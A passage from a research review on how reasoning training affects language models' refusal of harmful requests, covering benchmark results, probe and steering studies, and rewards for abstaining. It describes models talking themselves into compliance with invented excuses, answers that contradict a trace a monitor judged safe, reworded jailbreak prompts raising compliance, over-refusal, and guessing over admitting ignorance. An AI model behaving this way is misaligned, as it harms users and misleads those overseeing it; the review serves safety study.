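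Excessive caution probably doesn't explain all of these refusals. When the researchers put five worked examples before the question, the smallest SFT model's refusal rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. Five examples of moral judgements would be unlikely to stop a model from refusing if it had been trained into excessive caution about making them. More likely, the model had lost the ability to give a bare verdict on request, and the examples restored it by showing the format. That explanation doesn't work for the two larger models, which refused even more often with the examples (81.1 and 90.2 per cent).

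The news questions fit the same pattern. Models should decline questions about events from August to December 2025, which happened after every model's training data ended. The SFT models declined 77 per cent of these questions, but they also declined 74 per cent of the questions about 2023, which they should have tried to answer, so they barely distinguished between the two periods. The distilled and GRPO models had the opposite fault and declined recent questions less often than the chat models did.

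The GRPO averages need even more care, because they combine very different models. DeepScaleR refused 46.4 per cent of the ethics questions, while the two Qwen3 models refused 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. Also, the chat models that Kini and colleagues call matched baselines aren't the models that the GRPO training started from. The developers of DeepScaleR applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is in the distillation group. Qwen3-4B came out before Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the chat model that serves as its baseline. For DeepScaleR, the study's own results allow a proper before-and-after comparison:

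| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (starting model) | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless ethics question | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| Declines a question about late 2025 | 29.1% | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| Toxicity when continuing a toxic sentence | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Expresses a stereotype, neutral prompt | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning changed very little here. Nearly all of the difference between DeepScaleR and the chat model was already present before this training, including most of the stereotyping that Kini and colleagues attribute to GRPO. The training was still strong enough to have side effects, since it raised accuracy from 82.8 to 87.2 per cent on MATH500 and from 16.7 to 43.3 per cent on AIME.

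Kini and colleagues suggest that drift explains the damage. They measured drift as the KL divergence between each 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and the chat model. On the ethics prompts, the divergence was 19 for DeepScaleR, 27 for the distilled model and 410 for the SFT model. The SFT model also drifted furthest on the news and toxicity prompts, and had the worst results on toxicity and the ethics questions.

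However, divergence is only loosely linked to changes in behaviour. On the questions about late 2025, DeepScaleR and the distilled model had divergences of 8 and 12, lower than the 13 between the chat model and its base model, yet they declined half as often as the chat model. The measure also adds up differences over the whole response, so models that write long traces tend to score high regardless of what the traces contain. Kini and colleagues call the analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

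### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Most of these comparisons involve finished models, and the steps between them are unknown or numerous. Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and 436 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged only the final answers, not the reasoning traces.

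| Checkpoint | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Base + reinforcement learning, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
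| Base + reinforcement learning, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Base + reinforcement learning, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Base + reinforcement learning, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Base + reinforcement learning, mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |

SFT sharply cut the unsafe rate in both the Instruct (chat) and Think (reasoning) branches. The Think branch was trained on reasoning traces, as was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct when its unsafe rate rose from 9.8 per cent to 25 or 44 per cent. DPO then made both branches somewhat less safe, and *Similar Models Learn Differently* found the same for DPO on general preference data.

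The last step in the Think branch comes closest here to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning on a reasoning model that already refuses. The unsafe rate fell from 12.2 to 7.6 per cent on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2 to 15.3 per cent on AILuminate, although the prompts for that stage had no safety category. In the Instruct branch, the rate fell slightly on one benchmark and rose slightly on the other. Changes that small mean little, because when Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct SFT checkpoint at the same settings, its unsafe rate was 3.9 instead of 3.0 per cent on SORRY-Bench and 5.4 instead of 4.8 per cent on AILuminate.

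The Think model was less safe than the Instruct model at every stage. The final gap is 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The branches differ in their data and objectives throughout, and Latif and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to reasoning. Since the gap is already there after SFT, the final round of reinforcement learning can't have created it.

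The last five rows come from models that went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3 to 55.7 per cent, depending on what the training rewarded. Training on mathematics barely changed the rate, lowering it slightly on one benchmark and raising it slightly on the other. Training on general prompts raised it well above the base model's. One plausible reason is that the base model often fails to answer any question properly, and a model that has learned to be responsive answers harmful questions too.

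The low rate after training on instruction following, without any safety data, is harder to explain. It might reflect refusals, evasive answers or answers too poor to be useful. The change of format could also explain part of the differences, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and the other models chat prompts.

### Switching thinking on without any training

A reasoning model differs from a chat model in both its training and what it does when it answers. Researchers can test the effect of thinking separately with Qwen3 models, because users can switch thinking on or off without changing the parameters. Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off on the same two benchmarks and pooled the results.

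| Qwen3 model | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made the final answers less safe at all four model sizes, though the evidence for the largest model is borderline (p = 0.0535). The share of unsafe responses rose more, by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, when the judge also counted harmful content in the reasoning trace. The increases were larger still with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which measures whether a response fulfils the request. By that measure, the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance rate was 37.1 per cent with thinking off and 58.6 per cent with thinking on.

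Training did not cause these differences, since both modes use the same weights. They show how much the mode alone can affect a comparison between a chat model and a reasoning model. The increases for Qwen3, which range from 1.7 to 9.1 points, are about as large as the gap between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct. Someone who tested Qwen3's chat and thinking modes and assumed they were separately trained models would conclude that reasoning training had damaged refusal.

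The result also goes against a common expectation that a model will refuse more reliably when it has time to deliberate. Latif and colleagues point out that some developers have improved safety by training models to reason about safety rules. Thinking by itself evidently doesn't improve safety in Qwen3.

### Why the results point in different directions

Cho and colleagues say in their abstract that RLVR can maintain or improve safety, while Latif and colleagues say in theirs that more reasoning raised the unsafe rate in every case. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups mostly measured different things.

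The training method accounts for much of the variation in how refusal changed. The reinforcement learning results here include only runs that started from a model with refusal training and that the researchers compared with that same model. The unsafe rate rose by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points in the three chat models of Cho and colleagues, and changed by between −4.6 and +0.9 points in the two Olmo 3 branches. SFT on mathematics traces added 15 points in OpenThinker and 34 in s1.1. The tests and judges differ, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but both SFT increases were much larger than any in these reinforcement learning runs.

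The Olmo 3 figures show that SFT doesn't always weaken refusal. Its effect depends on where the model starts and what the traces contain. Olmo 3 Think started from a base model with no refusal training to lose, and its SFT data included many safety prompts that could teach it to refuse. OpenThinker and s1.1 started from a chat model that already refused, and Cho and colleagues list mathematics as the only task for both. Training a model to imitate thousands of solutions, with no refusals among them, would probably make it refuse less. This is the most likely explanation of why SFT improved refusal in Olmo 3 Think and weakened it in OpenThinker and s1.1, but no one has tested it by training the same model on the same traces with and without the safety prompts.

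The meaning of an unchanged unsafe rate also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered most harmful requests before RLVR and still answered about half of them after GRPO. This counts as a success for safety in Cho and colleagues' pooled average, but it is nearly irrelevant to someone deciding whether to apply RLVR to a chat model.

Chat models learn to refuse within a particular prompt format, with markers for the user's turn and the model's turn. Cho and colleagues replaced that format with a minimal one and made every answer begin with an invitation to think step by step, which is also how they prompted their own models during RLVR. This treats all the models alike, but it may have weakened the chat models' refusals before the comparison started, which would make any later loss look smaller. When they removed the opening phrase for the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model, its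 harmfulness scores changed. They didn't repeat the whole comparison without the phrase, so the size of the bias is unknown. Latif and colleagues used each chat model's own format, with thinking on for the reasoning models, so their comparisons include the effect of thinking mode.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

DeepSeek-R1 is the most widely discussed case of a reasoning model that refuses too little. Latif and colleagues cite a 2025 safety assessment by Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues that found weaker refusal in R1-class models. DeepSeek used a safety reward late in R1's training, so any remaining weakness persisted despite some effort to prevent it. It is unclear how much of that weakness came from reasoning training, because R1 started from a base model and DeepSeek released no chat version of it from just before the reasoning stages to compare it with.

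The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 have been easier to study, and their safety results are consistently poor. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 55.2 per cent on AILuminate and 58.2 per cent on SORRY-Bench for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, compared with 10.8 and 5.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the chat model of the same size. They also cite the paper on STAR-1, a method for repairing refusal, which found that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model responded safely only 45.4 per cent of the time, averaged over four test suites. The fall from 80 to 20 per cent in the HADES test of Kini and colleagues is consistent with these results.

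These figures matter to anyone who replaces a chat model with a distilled one, but they don't show that distillation removed refusals, because none of the four distilled models started from the chat model that Kini and colleagues paired it with. DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions on Qwen's mathematics models, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama versions on base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point of the 7-billion-parameter version, had an unsafe rate of 59.8 per cent in the tests of Cho and colleagues before any reasoning training. A distilled model that starts there and gives harmful help about half the time may never have learned to refuse. Measuring the effect of distillation would require testing the starting model and the distilled model on the same prompts with the same judge.

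### Commercial models

The large commercial reasoning models refuse harmful requests much more reliably. According to a survey by Kini and colleagues, the technical reports for OpenAI's o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all include safety and bias evaluations. But scores for a finished model reflect both its safety training and its reasoning training, and outsiders can't separate the two effects because they don't have access to earlier checkpoints.

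Latif and colleagues tested three such models themselves instead of relying on developers' figures:

| Model | Unsafe rate, AILuminate | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.3% | 4.8% |

The providers' own filters explain part of this result. On about a fifth of the prompts, GPT-5.5 returned nothing or the provider blocked the request, and Latif and colleagues counted those cases as safe. Excluding them raises its rates only to 3.0 and 4.3 per cent. So a model can reason well and still refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. But reasoning training may have weakened refusal before the developers repaired it.

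Models also tend to refuse harmful requests more often when they are worded plainly. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including slang, ciphers, translations and several kinds of persuasion, and used the benchmark's own judge, which is stricter. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23.2 per cent of the original requests and 58.5 per cent when the request came with a logical argument for complying. GPT-5.5's rate rose less, from 17.0 per cent to 26.1 per cent in its worst style.

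Rewording harmful requests changed which of two small models fulfilled more of them. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model that Latif and colleagues trace to Qwen2.5-3B, fulfilled 38.5 per cent of the original requests, compared with 28.2 per cent for Qwen's chat model of that size. In the rewording style that drew the most compliance from each model, the chat model fulfilled 94.3 per cent and VibeThinker 58.8 per cent. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because VibeThinker often failed to finish its answer.

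There is much less evidence on over-refusal. The five collections that Cho and colleagues used contain only prompts that a model ought to handle cautiously, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a separate test with harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on either set of prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct's unsafe rate of 3.0 per cent after SFT, the lowest in the stage-by-stage comparison, could therefore reflect good judgement or a tendency to refuse harmless requests too, such as how to kill a frozen process.

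## What happens inside the model when refusal weakens

After reasoning training, a model may start helping with harmful requests because it no longer represents them as harmful, or because it still does but this no longer leads it to refuse. The rate of unsafe responses can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have examined the model's reasoning traces and its activations while it generates them. Most results favour the second explanation, but they come largely from models trained by SFT, and some measurements have more than one plausible interpretation.

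### Probes and directions

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the model is about to refuse. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not be using it.

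Researchers typically find a refusal direction by averaging the model's activations for requests it refuses and subtracting the average for requests it answers. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones, the direction would be (2, 0). Only the first number would matter, so a new activation of (2.5, 4) would lie closer to the refusals, because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1.

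Researchers can also add a direction to the activations or remove it and see whether the model behaves differently. This is called steering, and unlike probing, it tests cause and effect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing one direction made chat models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

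The single direction turned out to be a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them changed the refusal rate in nearly the same way. More importantly for reasoning models, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, whose work is described in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards can suppress refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. Reasoning training might have a similar effect without any such prompt.

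### Excuses in the reasoning trace

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) describe models that reason their way into answering requests they were trained to refuse. They asked s1.1-7B for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the prompt did not mention security work. It then gave an outline. Other traces contained assumptions that the question was hypothetical or that the user lived in a country with different laws.

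Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. Between 60 and 95 per cent of the answers were unsafe, compared with less than 5 per cent for the ordinary models used as baselines. They counted even vague guidance as unsafe. Self-jailbreaking, as detected by GPT-5, accounted for 20 to 60 per cent of the unsafe answers, so a good deal of the failure has another explanation.

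In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Reasoning models also labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the prompts unsafe when asked to classify them. This classification result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prompt in the benchmark is harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100 per cent. *Self-Guard* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing. When the prompt included a safety reminder, nearly all traces contained words such as "harmful" or "illegal", but the models refused much less often, especially when the prompts were adversarial.

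Yong and Bach took most of their internal measurements on s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 science and mathematics examples. They extracted two directions from the starting model, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. At the last token of a harmful prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could excuse the request, s1.1-7B already scored far higher on compliance than the starting model.

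They then took 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking and measured both scores before and after the sentence containing the excuse. For comparison, they had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained one:

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten, without it | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

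The text before the sentence was identical in both conditions, so the difference comes from the sentence itself. This is good causal evidence about the internal scores, but it doesn't show how the excuse affected the final answer.

Yong and Bach tested how steering affects the answer by letting the model make its excuse and then strengthening the perceived-harm direction. Without steering, about 90 per cent of the answers scored 3 out of 5, which the judge's instructions define as an accurate outline with some specific details. Refusals became more common as the steering became stronger, and weakening the compliance direction also increased them. The model could evidently still refuse after excusing the request. The test shows that restoring perceived harm is enough to bring refusal back, but not quite that its loss caused the original failure.

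The level of harm the model initially perceives in a request is uncertain. Before its trace began, s1.1-7B appeared to represent the StrongREJECT prompts as safe when Yong and Bach computed the perceived-harm direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they computed it from prompt tokens. In the trace they examined sentence by sentence, perceived harm fell at the excuses with either method, so the changes in perceived harm are more trustworthy than its absolute levels.

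The model doesn't seem to have copied its excuses for complying from the s1.1 training data, since Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", there. This self-jailbreaking doesn't always lead to compliance. When they trained another version of s1.1-7B with a few safety examples, about 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. It probably refused anyway because its compliance score was lower.

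### A sharp drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, locate the failure later. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from the last layer's activation at the final token. The probe was more than 95 per cent accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every position in the traces of reasoning models responding to harmful requests.

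In the models that did poorly on safety tests, the predicted probability of refusal rose early in the trace and levelled off at about the same value as in related models that refuse well. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that did better on the tests, including Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop. Cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

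Yin and colleagues interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse. But the probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so it could have reached its accuracy by detecting harmful topics rather than refusal. In that case, the plateau would show only that the model still represented the request as harmful.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Thinking Backfires* by measuring two distinctions in Qwen3-4B. The first was between harmful and harmless requests, and the second was between refusing harmful requests and complying with them. With thinking on, the first distinction remained clear throughout, but the second blurred within the reasoning trace. If the models that Yin and colleagues tested are similar, the plateau they found may mostly reflect recognition of harm.

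Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the cliff study, Yin and colleagues fed each head's contribution at the cliff into the probe separately and found a small number of heads that strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off about 3 per cent of the heads cut the unsafe rate to below 10 per cent in poorly aligned models. These heads therefore help to cause the harmful answers, however one interprets the plateau.

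Switching off parts of a network can also make its answers less harmful by damaging them, so a lower unsafe rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has regained its ability to refuse. Yin and colleagues limited the number of attention heads they removed because removing many can make the text collapse, and they note that one component often serves several functions.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answer contradicted its reasoning trace. The trace included a plan to avoid harmful content, and an automatic safety judge labelled the trace safe, but the answer encouraged self-harm. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but someone who monitored only the trace would have missed the harmful answer.

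### How early the outcome is settled

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied the question without relying on a probe. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and generated five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. An evaluator scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

In all four models, fixing the reasoning trace made the outcome much more predictable. The choice of trace shouldn't matter if the model decides before it starts the trace. If half the answers follow one trace and all score 0, while the other half follow another and all score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall but zero within each trace, so the trace accounts for all of the variation. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation among answers following the same trace was only 0.003.

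Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested how early in a trace the outcome was settled. They kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model regenerate the rest ten times, then kept the first two sentences, and so on. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different traces for the same prompt led to opposite outcomes. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation in outcome disappeared within the first few sentences, and often after just one. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the trace.

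Yamaguchi and colleagues tested five opening sentences with nearly the same meaning for one prompt about identity theft. The distilled Llama model's average compliance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98, depending on the opening it continued. The openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same teacher. The researchers suggest that both students inherited an association between certain openings and refusal.

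This may help explain why imitating mathematics solutions weakens refusal. Such solutions tend to begin by restating the problem as something to work out, and several of the unsafe traces that Yong and Bach print begin the same way. A model that has learned to open every response like this may be more likely to comply. Neither group tested this idea by changing the openings in the training data.

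Later reasoning may have little influence on a decision the model has already made at the start of its reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that, on easier reasoning problems, researchers could often read the final answer from the activations of the first few tokens. The rest of the trace might then partly rationalise an answer the model had already reached.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions from the four models. Removing these directions increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. Refusal seems to be harder to separate from other abilities in these models.

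### Neurons that serve both mathematics and refusal

Yan and colleagues offer a possible reason for that mixing. They trained eight models by SFT on mathematics and compared each with its starting model. After training on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions, the share of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total rise, and the share fell very slightly in two other models.

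The reasoning itself is a likely cause of the weaker refusal, since exposure to mathematical language alone evidently wasn't enough. In a control experiment where the models were given the same kind of input but only had to copy earlier text, the share of harmful responses fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points after training on reasoning.

The style of reasoning made a larger difference. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to add shortcuts to one set of solutions, such as confirming a first guess without checking it or following only part of the instructions, and to remove such shortcuts from a second set. The harmful share rose by about 15 points on average after training on the solutions with shortcuts and about 2 points after training on the cleaned-up ones. Solutions in the two sets were similar in length, so long traces alone can't explain the result.

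To look for a shared mechanism, Yan and colleagues identified neurons that were more active when a model refused a request than when it accepted a closely matched one. Switching these neurons off raised the share of harmful responses by 13.3 points and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered the two measures by 2.2 and 7.3 points, respectively. This is causal evidence that refusal and mathematical ability depend on some of the same neurons.

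Whether training damages refusal through those neurons is less certain. Yan and colleagues constructed an entanglement score from two changes: how much the neurons' activity on harmful requests shrank during training, and how much their activity on mathematics grew. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are large. Changes of 0.2 and 0.6 would give 0.3, while a change of zero in either would give zero. They correlated the score with the loss of refusal across eight checkpoints of each run:

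| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement in safety neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Entanglement in random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 |

The entanglement score has the best average, but the results vary a lot by model. With eight data points, a correlation has to be about 0.71 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so only Qwen3-4B clearly passes. In OLMo2-1B, random neurons did almost as well and KL divergence did better. Successive checkpoints also aren't independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. These results are consistent with competition for shared neurons but don't establish it as the cause.

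### Masked, or never there

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that reasoning training masks a model's refusal mechanisms but leaves them intact. In both R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut the rate of unsafe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 29 to 1 per cent. On JailbreakBench, another such set, the rate fell less, from 45 to 23 per cent in the Qwen model and from 33 to 17 per cent in the Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of maths problems, dropped by 11 points in each model, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that reasoning and refusal were suppressing each other.

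Researchers removed neurons that mattered for reasoning, except those that also ranked highly on safety data. The models became clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20 per cent of neurons made no difference. This suggests that training had not erased the ability to refuse, since deleting more of the network shouldn't bring back an erased ability.

Some of the improvement may come from the design of the test. Li and colleagues built the safety data from AdvBench, one of their two test sets, and chose how many neurons to remove using results on JailbreakBench, the other. The random removal had neither advantage. A stronger control would remove neurons for an unrelated skill while protecting the safety neurons in the same way.

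A larger problem is that "masking" implies the models could refuse before their reasoning training. Li and colleagues note that the R1-distilled models weren't trained from aligned models. The hidden ability to refuse could have come from DeepSeek-R1's traces during distillation. The experiment supports the claim that these models contain an unused ability to refuse, but it can't show that reasoning training masked an earlier one.

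OpenThinker-7B is a better case for masking, because it started from an aligned chat model. Li and colleagues' repair method, which trains a model to resemble its own pruned version on harmful prompts, also worked on it, but they report neuron-removal results only for the two distilled models.

### Whether the accounts can all hold

Each of these studies includes at least one intervention, but what the interventions establish is narrower than the full account in every case.

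| Account | Causal evidence | Less certain | Models in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | Excuses change internal scores; steering restores refusal | Whether lower perceived harm caused the original failure | s1.1-7B |
| Refusal cliff | Switching off certain attention heads lowers the unsafe rate | Whether the plateau is an intention to refuse | Several reasoning models, with most detail on two R1 distillations |
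| Early decision | Fixing the trace or its opening changes the outcome | Whether distillation is the reason | R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B |
| Shared neurons | Switching off safety neurons harms refusal and mathematics | Whether changes in them explain the loss of refusal | Eight models after SFT |
| Masking | Removing reasoning neurons lowers the unsafe rate | Where the hidden ability came from | Two R1 distillations |

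The findings conflict most obviously on timing. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the opening sentence often determines whether the model refuses, yet the refusal score stays high until the end of the trace. These findings may both be true, since the opening could determine what kind of trace follows, and the attention heads at the end could then respond to that trace by switching the model into answering. The prompts also differ, because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected ones that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

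The findings on self-jailbreaking and the refusal cliff are harder to reconcile. In s1.1-7B, perceived harm falls at each excuse in the middle of the trace, whereas the cliff study finds a plateau. The excuses come at different points in different traces, so averaging over many traces could smooth out the dips. The two kinds of model may also fail differently. Applying both measurements to the same traces would help decide between these explanations, but neither group did so.

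Shared neurons and masking could both be true of the same model. Training may alter some neurons that serve both reasoning and refusal, while other reasoning neurons mask refusal. Li and colleagues removed reasoning and kept refusal, which suggests that the two don't use exactly the same neurons. But they deliberately spared the neurons that mattered for both, so their result doesn't rule out some overlap.

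All of the accounts are consistent with the model still having the information that a request is harmful. That information is present in the reasoning traces of s1.1-7B and in the activations of Qwen3-4B, and several interventions restore refusal without teaching the model anything new about harm. Some information could still be lost, however. Yan and colleagues found that refusal and compliance became harder to tell apart inside Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on reasoning, even with thinking off.

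### How much of this applies to reinforcement learning

All the internal comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its true starting model involve SFT. SFT produced s1.1-7B and the eight models that Yan and colleagues trained, and the R1 distillations are SFT models too. SFT on reasoning traces usually weakens a chat model's refusal much more than RLVR does, so it is the natural place to look for a mechanism, but that mechanism may not apply to RLVR.

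Yong and Bach list two of their nine models as trained only by reinforcement learning. According to their footnote, one of them, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, started from an R1 distillation, but they compared it with an ordinary Qwen chat model. Its excuses could therefore come from the distillation. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, also produced excuses, but they list its starting model only as "Qwen3" and did not measure its internals before and after training.

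Qwen3-Thinking, one of several models in the cliff study that Yin and colleagues class as RLVR-based, has little or no cliff, so RLVR doesn't always produce one. In the resampling study, GPT-OSS-20B, the only model trained directly by reinforcement learning, settles on refusal more gradually than the distilled Llama model. But it is also larger, and its developers taught it to reason about safety rules. These differences could explain the more gradual change just as well as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

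A cleaner test would start with a chat model that refuses reliably and train two copies to the same accuracy, one by SFT on mathematics traces and the other by RLVR. It would then apply the same probes and steering to the original and both copies.

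## Saying "I don't know" after training on problems with answers

Reasoning models often identify a question as unanswerable but answer it anyway, much as they may identify a request as harmful but still comply. The cause is easier to trace than it is for refusal, because the usual RLVR reward gives no credit for responding "I don't know".

### What a wrong answer has to cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

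p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). RLVR normally sets c to 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. With c = 1, answering is better than abstaining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, its chance of being right must be above 75 per cent.

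*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, along with the matching penalty for wrong answers. It lists a penalty of 2 for a 75 per cent threshold, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

The penalty also changes what a single GRPO update does. In the earlier example, a model made eight attempts at a problem. Three were correct, four were wrong and one ended in an admission of ignorance. These are the advantages under each penalty:

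| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 50% | +1.21 | −0.94 | +0.13 |
| 3 | 75% | +1.12 | −0.99 | +0.59 |

A penalty of 1 is enough for the update to slightly encourage the abstention, because the model was right in three of the seven attempts where it gave an answer (43 per cent), below the 50 per cent threshold.

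A penalty for wrong answers can't help if the model never abstains, because RLVR reinforces only what the model samples. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, had this problem with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small chat model from IBM. They gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for "I don't know", so abstaining was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was below 37.5 per cent. They also prompted the model to answer only if it was certain. But on open-ended mathematics problems the starting model abstained 0.03 per cent of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight attempts would contain an abstention. After training, the model answered 34 per cent of the test problems wrongly and abstained on none.

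Jha and colleagues got around this by first using SFT on data in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39 per cent of problems, got 26 per cent wrong and got 35 per cent right. The model trained without the SFT step got 66 per cent right, so the model trained with it abstained on many problems that it could have solved.

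### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the usual reward affects abstention by testing four models before and after RLVR. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two were chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, on 40,007 competition problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

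They then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer:

- UMWP: 600 mathematical word problems that people had labelled unanswerable
- SelfAware: 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located
- SUM: 246 competition problems that the researchers had made unanswerable and checked by hand

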